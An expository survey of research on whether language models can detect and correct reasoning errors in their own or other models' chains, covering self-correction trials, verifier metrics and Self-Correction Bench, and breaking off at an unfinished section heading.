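# Self-checking and cross-model checking of reasoning by language models

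## What it means to check one's own reasoning or another model's

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. When a problem takes several steps, the model can write them out as a reasoning chain before it answers. Chains contain errors, and an early error usually carries through to the answer. A common remedy is to have a language model check the chain, either the one that wrote it or a different one. People use both arrangements, and Song (2026) points out in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that some coding assistants already have built-in review by a second model. It is not obvious which arrangement catches more errors, and it is harder still to say why, because replacing the checker always changes several things at once.

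The solver is the model that wrote the reasoning chain. A verifier is a model that judges whether a solution is correct, and a critic is a model that points out errors and explains them. A model family is one developer's line of models with shared training data and methods, such as Alibaba's Qwen3. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes self-verification, where the solver and verifier are the same model, from within-family and cross-family verification. Families can overlap, though. The paper's "DeepSeek" family, for instance, consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model.

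### One wrong solution and four ways to check it

A shop buys coats at 80 dollars each and adds 50 percent to set its price. In a sale it takes 25 percent off that price. What do three coats cost in the sale? Suppose a model answers like this:

1. Adding 50 percent to 80 dollars gives a price of 120 dollars.
2. The discount is 25 percent of 80 dollars, which is 20 dollars.
3. In the sale a coat costs 120 − 20 = 100 dollars.
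4. Three coats cost 3 × 100 = 300 dollars.

Step two is wrong. The discount applies to the original price of 120 dollars, so it is 30 dollars. One coat therefore costs 90 dollars, and three cost 270. The reasoning in steps three and four is correct, but it uses the wrong number from step two.

The simplest check is to ask the model that wrote an answer to review it in the same conversation. The model then receives the conversation as one long text, divided by role labels that mark each part as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the system (the standing instructions). The coat solution sits under the model's own label, which can greatly affect whether the model corrects a mistake in it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a simple example in which a model receives the question of what 1 + 1 is, followed by a sentence giving the answer as 3. The model replies that the answer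 is 2 if that sentence is part of the user's message, but ends its turn without correcting the error if the sentence carries the model's own label.

A user can instead paste the problem and the solution into a new conversation. In this fresh context, the same model checks the solution without seeing the exchange that produced it. Its knowledge and reasoning tendencies are unchanged, but the solution is now labeled as coming from the user, and the surrounding text is different. In practice, other things often change as well. For example, Song compared review in the original session with review in a fresh one, but the fresh reviewer also couldn't see the original request, so the comparison varied both the context and the information available.

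The user could also paste the solution into a smaller model of the same family. This model gets the same input the author got in the fresh context. It was trained on similar data, so it probably has similar gaps and sets problems out in a similar way, but it is weaker. Or the user could choose a model from another family, which has different training data and tendencies and may be weaker or much stronger than the author.

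### Three explanations for a difference

Suppose the model from the other family catches the mistake in step two, but the model that wrote the reasoning misses it when asked to check in the same conversation. This difference could have at least three causes.

When a model misses its own mistake and a model from another family catches it, the cause could be presentation, shared ignorance or ability. If it is presentation, the author is able to see that the discount applies to 120 dollars, but doesn't notice this when the text is labeled as its own. If it is shared ignorance, solver and checker have the same gap, which may be a missing fact or just a habit, such as taking every percentage from the first price mentioned. Whatever made the author take 25 percent of 80 also makes it accept that step on a second reading, and the other family happens not to have that gap. If it is ability, the other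 model is better at percentages and would have caught the mistake whoever had written it.

Each cause, acting alone, predicts a different pattern of success over the four ways of checking:

| Checker | If only presentation matters | If only shared ignorance matters | If only ability matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author, same conversation | Low | Low | Author's level |
| Author, fresh context | Rises | Stays low | Author's level |
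| Smaller model, same family | Stays up | Stays low | Falls |
| Model of another family | Stays up | Rises | Follows that model's strength |

Comparing a model's checks in the same conversation with its checks in a fresh context is the natural way to test the effect of presentation, because the model stays the same. Testing for shared ignorance requires two checkers, one from the solver's model family and one from outside it, whose abilities are equal, which is hard to arrange. Song acknowledges that replacing the reviewer also changes its capability, and that none of the experiment's comparisons isolates the effect of being a different model.

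Lu and colleagues control presentation differently, by giving every verifier the same prompt, even when a model is checking its own solution. The prompt casts the verifier as a teacher evaluating a student's answer and does not identify the model that wrote it. Their self-verification is therefore the fresh-context kind, and role labels cannot explain any gap they find between self-verification and cross-family verification, although shared ignorance and differences in ability still can.

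It is also hard to tell from a single failure which cause was responsible. If the model works through the coat problem ten times and takes the discount from 80 dollars only once, the error was a slip, and a second look in a fresh context has a good chance of catching it. If it makes the same error all ten times, a fresh context will probably not help.

### Counting accepted solutions

A verifier can fail by rejecting correct solutions or by accepting wrong ones, and these failures have very different consequences. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct solutions that the verifier calls correct. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that it calls correct. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which is what matters to someone who will use the accepted solutions.

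Suppose two hypothetical verifiers check the same 100 solutions, 90 of which are correct. The lax verifier labels every solution correct. The selective one rejects some correct solutions but accepts few incorrect ones.

| | Lax verifier | Selective verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (of 90) | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (of 10) | 10 | 2 |
| True acceptance rate | 100% | 89% |
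| False acceptance rate | 100% | 20% |
| Precision | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy (share of right verdicts) | 90% | 88% |

When most solutions are right, a verifier that accepts every solution can have higher accuracy than a stricter one, even though it catches no errors. The wrong solutions are too few to lower its score much. Lu and colleagues therefore argue against judging verifiers by accuracy and instead use verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy.

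Precision has its own trap, because it depends on the solver as well as the verifier. If *a* is the solver's accuracy, *t* the true acceptance rate and *f* the false acceptance rate, then

precision = *a* × *t* / (*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*).

If the selective verifier is paired with a solver that is right only half the time, and both acceptance rates stay the same, precision drops from 98 to 82 percent. The verifier is no worse, but it accepts more wrong solutions because the solver produces more of them.

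Lax verifiers also occur in practice. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark on which models judge individual steps of difficult mathematical solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the great majority of steps correct. It therefore accepted a high share of the correct steps regardless of which model wrote them, and it could not find the errors in stronger models' work.

The same benchmark shows that false acceptance rates are easy to misread. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at spotting errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's result may partly reflect errors that are hard for any model to find, and not only a specific weakness at checking its own work. All three models compared found errors more easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them.

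*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these effects by fitting a statistical model only to answers already known to be wrong. The model has one term for how permissive each verifier is overall, another for how easy each solver's errors are to accept, and a third for cases where the verifier and solver are the same. The third term was positive for all six verifiers, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. A verifier that accepts 20 percent of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 37 percent of its own at the low end and about 68 percent at the high end. The questions were about medical images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reasoning chains. The odds ratios also don't explain why verifiers accept their own errors more often.

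### Detecting, locating and correcting

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) distinguishes three things that "catching an error" can mean. Detecting an error means saying that the solution is wrong. Locating it means naming the step where the first error occurs, which is step two in the coat problem. Correcting it means producing a solution that ends in the right answer, $270.

In practice, a model's ability to detect errors can differ from its ability to correct them. Li gave three older models harder problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and then tested them on the solutions they had got wrong. Claude 3 Haiku detected 15 of its 148 errors but corrected 43 when asked to verify its solution and fix any mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 137 of 168 but corrected only 45. A model can evidently correct an answer by solving the problem again, without recognising that the earlier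 answer was wrong. However, Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100 percent, and we don't know how many correct solutions GPT-3.5 Turbo would have rejected.

Scoring whether a checker has located an error is harder than it looks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports how often monitors (models set to watch over another's reasoning) flagged a faulty chain and named the correct first wrong step. They did so in 26 percent of cases without the answer and 38 percent with it. Having the answer cut the share of faulty chains they missed from 38 to 17 percent, but raised the share they flagged too late, at a step after the first error, from 21 to 35 percent. That would fit a checker that starts from the conclusion and works backwards, although the study's design does not establish this. In the coat problem, such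 a checker might flag the 300 dollars in step four, where the arithmetic is correct. A score that counts a flag anywhere in a faulty chain would record that as a success.

A model can also reach the right answer without mentioning the error. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong intermediate value into a model's reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning and explicitly identify anything wrong. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right final answer in 77 percent of trials but named the wrong value in only 17 percent. Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly in 70 percent and never named the wrong value. These figures are rough, with 30 tasks per model, but the gap between answering correctly and naming the error is far too wide to be noise.

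Whether reaching the right answer without identifying the error counts as self-correction depends on the purpose of the check. The answer is enough for someone who only wants the price of three coats, but it doesn't show which step to distrust or whether another system has already acted on the wrong number. Studies that appear to examine the same thing can therefore reach different results without contradicting each other. Tsui scores whether the model reaches the right final answer, while Chen and colleagues score whether it names and rejects the error.

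### Planted errors and own errors

The wrong value in that last experiment was a planted error, meaning one the experimenters inserted. An own error is one the tested model made itself. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from which kind of error they used.

An experimenter who plants an error knows where it is and can present the same text as the user's or as the model's own. If the model corrects the error in one case but not the other, it had the knowledge to correct it in both, and the difference came from how the text was presented. Tsui's measure, the self-correction blind spot, is based on this comparison.

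Planted errors are less realistic than the errors models make themselves. An experimenter who inserts 5 × 16 = 96, one of Chen and colleagues' examples, has probably chosen an error that the model would not have made and can easily see. Such tests almost entirely exclude errors that a checker misses because it shares the ignorance that caused them. Tsui accordingly describes the size of the blind spot as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use. Planted errors can also distort the count of false alarms. Each document or piece of code in Song's material contained five planted errors, and if a reviewer found another real defect, it was counted as a false positive.

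The distinction between planted errors and a model's own mistakes is not always clear. According to Song's logs, the model that wrote the material also inserted the errors, in separate sessions and on instruction. They count as planted errors for scoring, but the plausible mistakes a model produces when told to may well resemble the ones it makes unintentionally.

The errors people need caught are the ones a model makes itself, but the ignorance that caused an error can also keep the model from recognizing it. These errors come only from problems the model has already failed on, so its success at finding them will tend to understate how good it is at checking in general. When a model misses one of its own errors, it is usually impossible to tell whether it was unable to recognize the mistake or did not check for it.

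Tsui also took errors that models had made and not corrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from outside. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of problems. In those cases, the model had the knowledge to catch the error. In the other 90 percent or so, the model may have lacked that knowledge, or it may have had it and still not started to correct the error, so Tsui treats the figure as a lower bound.

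## Asking a model to correct itself without outside feedback

The first results on self-checking were encouraging. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had a model answer each question several times and test every candidate answer by working backwards from it. For arithmetic, the model adds the candidate answer to the problem as a known fact, hides one of the original numbers and tries to recover it. It repeats this several times for each number and picks the candidate that most often lets it recover the original numbers.

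In the coat problem, the right answer was 270 dollars and the wrong answer was 300. If the model hides the 80-dollar cost price and works back from 300, it gets about 88.89 dollars, so 300 fails the test. Working back from 270 gives 80. But a model that always calculates percentages from the cost price gets exactly 80 when it works back from 300 and 72 when it works back from 270, so it would confirm its wrong answer and reject the right one. Backward checking can therefore catch a slip, but it can't catch a misunderstanding that the model repeats in both directions.

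On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the method raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.8 to 65.1 percent. The weaker code-davinci-001 barely improved, from 13.84 to 13.92 percent. A simpler method, known as self-consistency, takes the most common of several answers. It brought code-davinci-002 to 78.0 percent, and adding the backward check brought it to 78.3. With the backward check, the model only chooses among answers it has already produced and never revises them, so the check can't help when all of them are wrong.

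### The case against self-correction

A year later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested revision itself. They prompted a model in three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It reviews its answer and writes feedback on it.
3. It answers the original question again, with the feedback in view.

A second round repeats steps two and three. The model gets no tools, test results or hints about whether its answer was right. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

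| Model | Questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
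| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Revision never helped, and how much it hurt depended on the model and the wording of the request. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score fell only from 91.5 to 91.0. They tested every model except GPT-3.5 on 200 questions per set, so that drop amounts to one question. So the evidence that revision didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm, at least for the better models.

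Earlier studies had reported large gains from much the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the stopping rule. The experimenters had compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as the two matched. With this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent, whereas without it accuracy fell to 38.1 percent. The rule prevents the model from changing a correct answer, so accuracy cannot fall. On a multiple-choice question, a model that just picks a new option each round will eventually reach the correct one.

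Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, accordingly split self-correction into two abilities, keeping correct answers and turning wrong ones into correct ones. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *k* the share of correct answers that the model keeps, and *r* the share of wrong answers that it repairs, then

accuracy after revision = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *r*.

Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*) × *r* is larger than *a* × (1 − *k*). A solver that is right 95 percent of the time has 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so its repair rate must be more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils correct answers. The condition gets harder to meet as the solver becomes more accurate. The stopping rule in the earlier studies fixed *k* at 1, so revision could not spoil correct answers.

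Huang and colleagues raised two further objections to the favorable results. First, a round of self-correction takes three calls to the model, and the same number of calls could instead produce three answers for a majority vote. On GSM8K, that vote raised the score of a slightly older version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7 to 82.5 percent. Second, some experimenters had put fuller instructions into the request for revision than into the original question. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt on a task of writing text under constraints, the first attempt scored 81.8, well above the 61.1 that revision had reached with the original prompts. Revising that attempt lowered the score to 75.1.

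### Finding the error or repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested whether self-correction fails because models cannot find their errors or because they cannot fix them. They collected 2,186 reasoning chains that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. For four of the five, human annotators marked the first wrong step, with almost perfect agreement. GPT-4, the best of five language models tested, correctly identified the first wrong step, or reported that there was none, in only 52.9 percent of cases.

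To test whether PaLM 2 could repair its reasoning, Tyen and colleagues told it where its first error was. The model discarded that step, generated alternatives until one differed from the original, and continued from there. On the object-tracking puzzles, this repaired 44 percent of the wrong answers, against 20 percent when the model restarted at a random step. On the other four tasks, restarting at the error repaired between 18 and 37 percent, clearly more than restarting at a random step on each task. They conclude that the bottleneck in self-correction is finding the error.

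That is a fair reading of the comparison, but "can correct them" is generous for a model that leaves more than half of its wrong answers wrong on every task. Giving the model the error's location also tells it which chains contain an error, so it leaves the others unchanged. The procedure still spoiled some answers that were right despite a faulty step. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the object-tracking puzzles, a solver with 50 percent accuracy would rise to 68.6 percent, while one with 99 percent accuracy would fall to 92.8 percent.

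An error location is much less useful when the model has guessed it itself. Li asked three models to name the faulty step in their wrong solutions and then gave them their own guess as a hint. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correction rate fell from 26.8 to 15.5 percent, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1 to 12.8 percent. DeepSeek-Chat corrected more errors with the hint, 8 out of 30 instead of 5, although Li writes that hints hurt all the models. The hint probably kept the other two working from a wrong diagnosis when they would have done better to start again.

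Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the work published up to May 2024 and found no reliable case of a model improving its reasoning on general tasks just because someone prompted it to. They allow three conditions under which self-correction works:

- Reliable feedback comes from outside, for example when the model can run its code and see whether it fails.
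- Developers have trained the model to correct itself, using a large amount of data.
- The task suits checking unusually well. If the answer is a list, for instance, the model can check each item separately, which is easier than producing the whole list.

The survey by Kamoi and colleagues also requires that, in a fair test, the model's first answer be the best it can give with the information used in the correction step. If the model can search the web only while revising, a better second answer shows that searching helps, but the model could have searched before its first answer. The survey also rules out using correct answers during revision, because a user who already had them would not need the model.

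### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li reports that more capable models corrected fewer of their own errors, though one might expect them to correct more if finding errors is the bottleneck. The three models attempted 500 problems each and produced 346 wrong solutions in total.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Corrected when asked to verify | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
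| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37% |

Li calls this a paradox and argues that it arises because stronger models make deeper errors. They seldom miscalculate, so their remaining errors are in how they set up the problem or in their logic, and rechecking doesn't fix these. As evidence, Li reports that 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors were miscalculations, compared with 22 percent of DeepSeek's.

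The evidence for a paradox is thin. DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5 with three more corrections, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The evidence from error types is weaker still, because each model classified its own errors, and Claude 3 Haiku detected only a tenth of its errors. DeepSeek's shares of 44, 33 and 22 percent fit four, three and two out of nine errors, or a multiple of those counts, but they don't fit a total of 30, so the classification apparently covers only some of its 30 errors.

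A simpler explanation is selection. A strong model gets the easy problems right, so the problems it fails on are mostly hard ones. A weak model also fails on many easy problems, and those are easy to repair. Take 90 easy problems and 10 hard ones. The weak model solves an easy problem on 70 percent of attempts and a hard one on 10 percent, and the strong model on 99 and 20 percent. Let both "correct" a wrong answer just by trying once more, with the same chances:

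| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at first attempt | 64% | 91% |
| Wrong answers on easy problems | 27 | 0.9 |
| Wrong answers on hard problems | 9 | 8 |
| Share of wrong answers repaired | 55% | 28% |

The strong model is better at both kinds of problem but still corrects a smaller share of its errors. This calculation doesn't take the depth of an error into account. To show that depth also matters, a study would have to compare the models on the same problems, for instance by giving GPT-3.5 the 30 problems that DeepSeek failed and counting how many it could correct. Li doesn't make that comparison, so selection is enough to explain the result for now.

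Li also let the models verify and solve again for up to three rounds, which raised the correction rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude to 68 and 61 percent. These figures have the weakness that Huang and colleagues found in earlier work. Every solution in the test was already wrong, so revising it could not make a correct one wrong. In actual use, the models would also revise correct solutions.

### Newer models

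Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the experiment on five newer models and counted both the errors the models fixed and the ones they introduced. The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, which ask for a true-or-false value for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding the values is hard, but the model can check them by going through the clauses one by one. The other tasks below are the multiple-choice parts of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The shares are calculated from the paper's counts.

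| Model | Task | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 0% | 74% | 75.6 → 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 38% | 20% | 35.0 → 34.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 77% | 12% | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | SAT | 0% | 100% | 97.0 → 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 3% | 25% | 84.0 → 85.1 |
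| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 27% | 16% | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Haiku's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose even though the model abandoned 77 percent of its correct answers. The score rose only because 89 percent of the first answers were wrong and some of the replacements happened to be right, which looks more like guessing again than correcting errors. On SAT, the same model kept every correct answer and corrected three quarters of the wrong ones. The difference fits Kamoi and colleagues' third condition, that the task must suit checking.

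Stav and colleagues also found gains on the open-ended tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard for all five models, from 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 11.7 for DeepSeek V3.1. Those tasks are closer to ordinary reasoning than SAT is, so it is no longer accurate to say flatly that models cannot self-correct. Within the benchmark, revision tended to help more on tasks whose answers are easy to check, although other language models rated how easy they were. The experiment doesn't settle Huang and colleagues' point about compute, because it doesn't include a majority vote with the same number of calls.

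Reasoning models are trained, usually through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to reason at length before answering, and they often check their steps without being asked. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested such models on the benchmark of PaLM 2's errors. OpenAI's o3 located the first error in 64 to 92 percent of chains of reasoning, depending on the task, compared with 17 to 62 percent for GPT-4. Part of this gap comes from the prompt, since the GPT-4 figures match those that Tyen and colleagues got by asking for the step number alone, with no room to reason. When GPT-4 could reason about each step, it reached 91 percent on the object-tracking puzzles, practically the same as o3's 92.

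Reasoning training seems to help models locate errors a good deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Of two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the reasoning-trained one was much better than the other at locating errors in word sorting (51 percent against 3) and bracket matching (38 against 15), and clearly better in logical deduction. The two were within a percentage point of each other on arithmetic and object tracking.

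These tests used errors by an older model. Von Recum and colleagues tested errors in a model's own reasoning. They interrupted nine open-weight reasoning models partway through a correct chain, inserted a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and let the model continue. The models still nearly always reached the right answer, often after an expression of doubt such as "wait". Smaller models were less reliable, and early disruptions did more damage than late ones. But the errors were planted, and the experiment used only problems that all nine models had solved before, so recovering from these disruptions doesn't show that the models notice what they don't know.

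If a model already checks its steps while reasoning, asking it to check again should help less. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* tested a range of correction methods on mathematics, commonsense questions and code. It found that the methods took a lot of time and brought limited improvement for reasoning models, among which it counts DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's small gains outside SAT are consistent with this, although a model with 84 percent accuracy also has less room to improve. The 2023 conclusion therefore still holds in a narrower form, that asking a strong model to look again adds little when the answer isn't easy to check. The stronger claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors is out of date.

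### Training a model to check itself

Newer work also addresses Kamoi and colleagues' condition about training. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One rewarded the model for solving the problem, and the other rewarded it only for correctly judging whether its own solution was right. Each training batch for judging contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model would gain nothing by accepting every solution.

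The two kinds of training led to similar accuracy in solving problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, the smallest model reached 20.2 percent after training to solve and 21.7 after training to judge, and the largest 38.9 and 38.4. The largest model also used about a quarter as much text per problem after training to judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues then tested how well the models judged solutions written by a different model, one that DeepSeek had derived from a Qwen model:

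| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

They conclude that learning to verify teaches a model to solve, but that learning to solve doesn't teach it to verify. The second claim holds for the two smaller models, but at 7 billion parameters, training to solve improved judgment almost as much as training to judge did. The table also shows that practice in checking their own solutions helped the models check another model's, which suggests that they learned something general about checking mathematics.

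Chen, Wang and colleagues discarded every problem on which all of the model's attempts were wrong, because such problems offered little to learn from. The model could sometimes solve the remaining problems, so its errors on them were closer to slips than to gaps in knowledge. This kind of training can teach a model to notice the coat mistake if the model makes it one time in ten, but it doesn't cover mistakes the model makes every time.

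*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage method for training models on single reasoning steps. The model first learns from 10,000 examples to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one. It then learns from 8,416 reasoning chains that already contain a wrong step to prefer a continuation that flags and repairs the step to one that leaves it uncorrected. Across seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.7 on GSM8K. The first stage, which contains no self-correction, produced most of the MATH gain, about 0.9 points by itself. The average gains were 1.4 and 0.9 points when GPT-4o explained each error, but the model was then learning from a stronger model.

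The same paper compares its method with two earlier ones, all applied to Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained with the earlier methods flagged 50 and 55 percent of their wrong steps but solved only 48.5 and 48.7 percent of the MATH problems, less than the 50.4 percent solved by the model without this training. The new method, with explanations, produced a model that flagged 36 percent of its wrong steps and solved 51.7 percent of the problems. Flagging more errors evidently doesn't help if the model also changes correct steps or replaces a wrong step with another wrong one.

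### What a trial with one model leaves open

The before-and-after trials don't show whether a different model would have caught more errors, because they only test models reviewing their own answers. When GPT-3.5 reviews its answer and makes it worse, the cause could be how the answer was presented, a lack of knowledge or a lack of ability, and the accuracy after revision would be the same in each case. Presentation is a serious possibility because the model is reviewing an answer it has just given, so Tsui's self-correction blind spot could apply. Kamoi and colleagues deliberately excluded revision by a second model from their main questions because it can't show whether a model can improve its own answers.

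Tyen and colleagues' data come closest to comparing self-checking with checking by another model. PaLM 2 wrote all the chains of reasoning, and both it and other models looked for the errors. With the best prompting method for each, PaLM 2 located 25 percent, GPT-4 53 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo 15 percent. These results are roughly what one would expect if only ability mattered, but the three models differ in so many ways that any extra difficulty PaLM 2 had with its own chains could easily go unnoticed. Tyen and colleagues expected PaLM 2's results on its own chains to be biased, and left the difference between self-evaluation and evaluation by another model to further work.

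## The same planted error shown as the model's own or as someone else's

PaLM 2 may have had trouble with its own chains because of how the test presented them, or because of some other difference between PaLM 2 and GPT-4. To isolate the effect of presentation, an experimenter has to keep the checker and the error fixed and change only who appears to have written the error. Tsui built Self-Correction Bench to do this on about 2,000 problems. Chen and colleagues later ran a smaller experiment that controlled the wording more tightly.

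### How Self-Correction Bench works

Each item in the benchmark is a question with a wrong answer or a faulty chain of reasoning, and Tsui shows it to a model in two ways. In the first, the user's message contains both the question and the faulty text. In the second, the user's message contains only the question, and the faulty text begins the model's own turn, as if the model had written it. The model continues from there. A separate model judges whether the continuation reaches the right answer.

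The items come in three sets:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with an answer that is off by one or the wrong way round.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school word problems. A language model took a correct solution, put one mistake into a given step and carried it through to a wrong answer. Some of the mistakes are slips in calculation. Others are bad plans or misreadings, like taking the discount on the coats from the cost price.
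- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems with more realistic errors. One asks in how many ways the eleven members of a Senate committee can sit at a round table if each party sits together. The faulty solution allows 60 orders for the five Democrats where there are 120, makes the same mistake for the five Republicans, and ends at 7,200 instead of 28,800.

The self-correction blind spot is then

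blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error as the model's own / accuracy with the error as the user's).

Tsui gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, some extra training. On GSM8K-SC, the resulting model reached the right answer in 55.6 percent of cases when the error was in the user's message and in 36.3 percent when it was in the model's own turn. The blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347, meaning that the model made about a third fewer corrections when the error was in its own turn. A blind spot of 0 would mean that the error's location made no difference, and a negative one would mean that the model corrected more errors in its own turn than in the user's message.

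Because the measure is a ratio, it can be large even when the two correction rates differ by only a few points. Without the extra training, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1 percent of the PRM800K-SC errors in the user's message and 2.0 percent in its own turn, which is a blind spot of 89 percent but a gap of 16 points. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot on GSM8K-SC, 33 percent, but its accuracy fell 32 points, from 97.4 to 65.5 percent.

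### What happened when the error moved

Tsui tested 14 open-weight models without reasoning training and found an average blind spot of 64.5 percent. The table gives their average accuracy in percent. The last three rows show accuracy when Tsui added a single word after the error in the model's own turn, so the model had to continue from that word.

| Where the error stands | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
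|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's own turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Own turn, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Own turn, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Own turn, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |

Trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, are the most informative because lack of knowledge can't explain failures on them. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B corrected only one of the 286 errors planted in its own turn, while Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 percent of the same errors. On PRM800K-SC, the blind spots ranged from 32 percent for Llama-3.3-70B to 97 percent for Mistral Small, so the average of 64.5 percent describes few of the models well.

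Tsui found the same pattern with mistakes that PaLM 2 had made, without being told to, on the puzzles that Tyen and colleagues collected. Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 99.6 percent of the time when a faulty chain of reasoning about swapped objects was in the user's message, but 9.6 percent of the time when the same chain was in its own turn. PaLM 2's mistakes count as planted errors here because Qwen3-14B didn't make them.

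Moving the faulty solution between the user's message and the model's own turn changes its apparent author, but it also changes whether the model has to write more. When the solution is in the user's message, the model has to reply, and the natural reply is an answer to the question. When the solution is in the model's own turn, the turn looks finished and the model can stop. Some of the blind spot may therefore arise because nothing prompts the model to continue, rather than from a tendency not to criticise its own text. The results for "But" and "However" are consistent with this, since adding either word makes the turn look unfinished and more than triples accuracy on GSM8K-SC.

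"Wait" worked best of the three and cut the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. With it, the models did slightly better on the trivial questions than when the error came from the user, but a gap of 8 to 12 points remained on the harder sets.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) helps to explain how one word can do so much. In that study, the experimenters gave models faulty chains at successive stages of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. They found that accuracy after the word "Wait" follows a simple mixture:

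accuracy after "Wait" = *e* × *b* + (1 − *e*) × *i*.

Here *e* is the share of continuations in which the model openly reconsiders the chain, and *b* is its accuracy when the text reads "Wait, I made a mistake". Its accuracy when it doesn't openly reconsider is *i*, which is about the same as its accuracy with no added word. If *e* is 60 percent, *b* is 80 percent and *i* is 30 percent, accuracy after "Wait" is 60 percent. On this account, "Wait" makes the model look for errors more often but doesn't make it better at repairing them. The share *e* rose as pre-training went on.

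Every item in Self-Correction Bench contains an error, so a word that hints at a mistake, such as "Wait", can only help. "Wait" might do harm on correct solutions, as requests for review did in the trials by Huang and colleagues, but the benchmark does not test this.

### Is the training data responsible?

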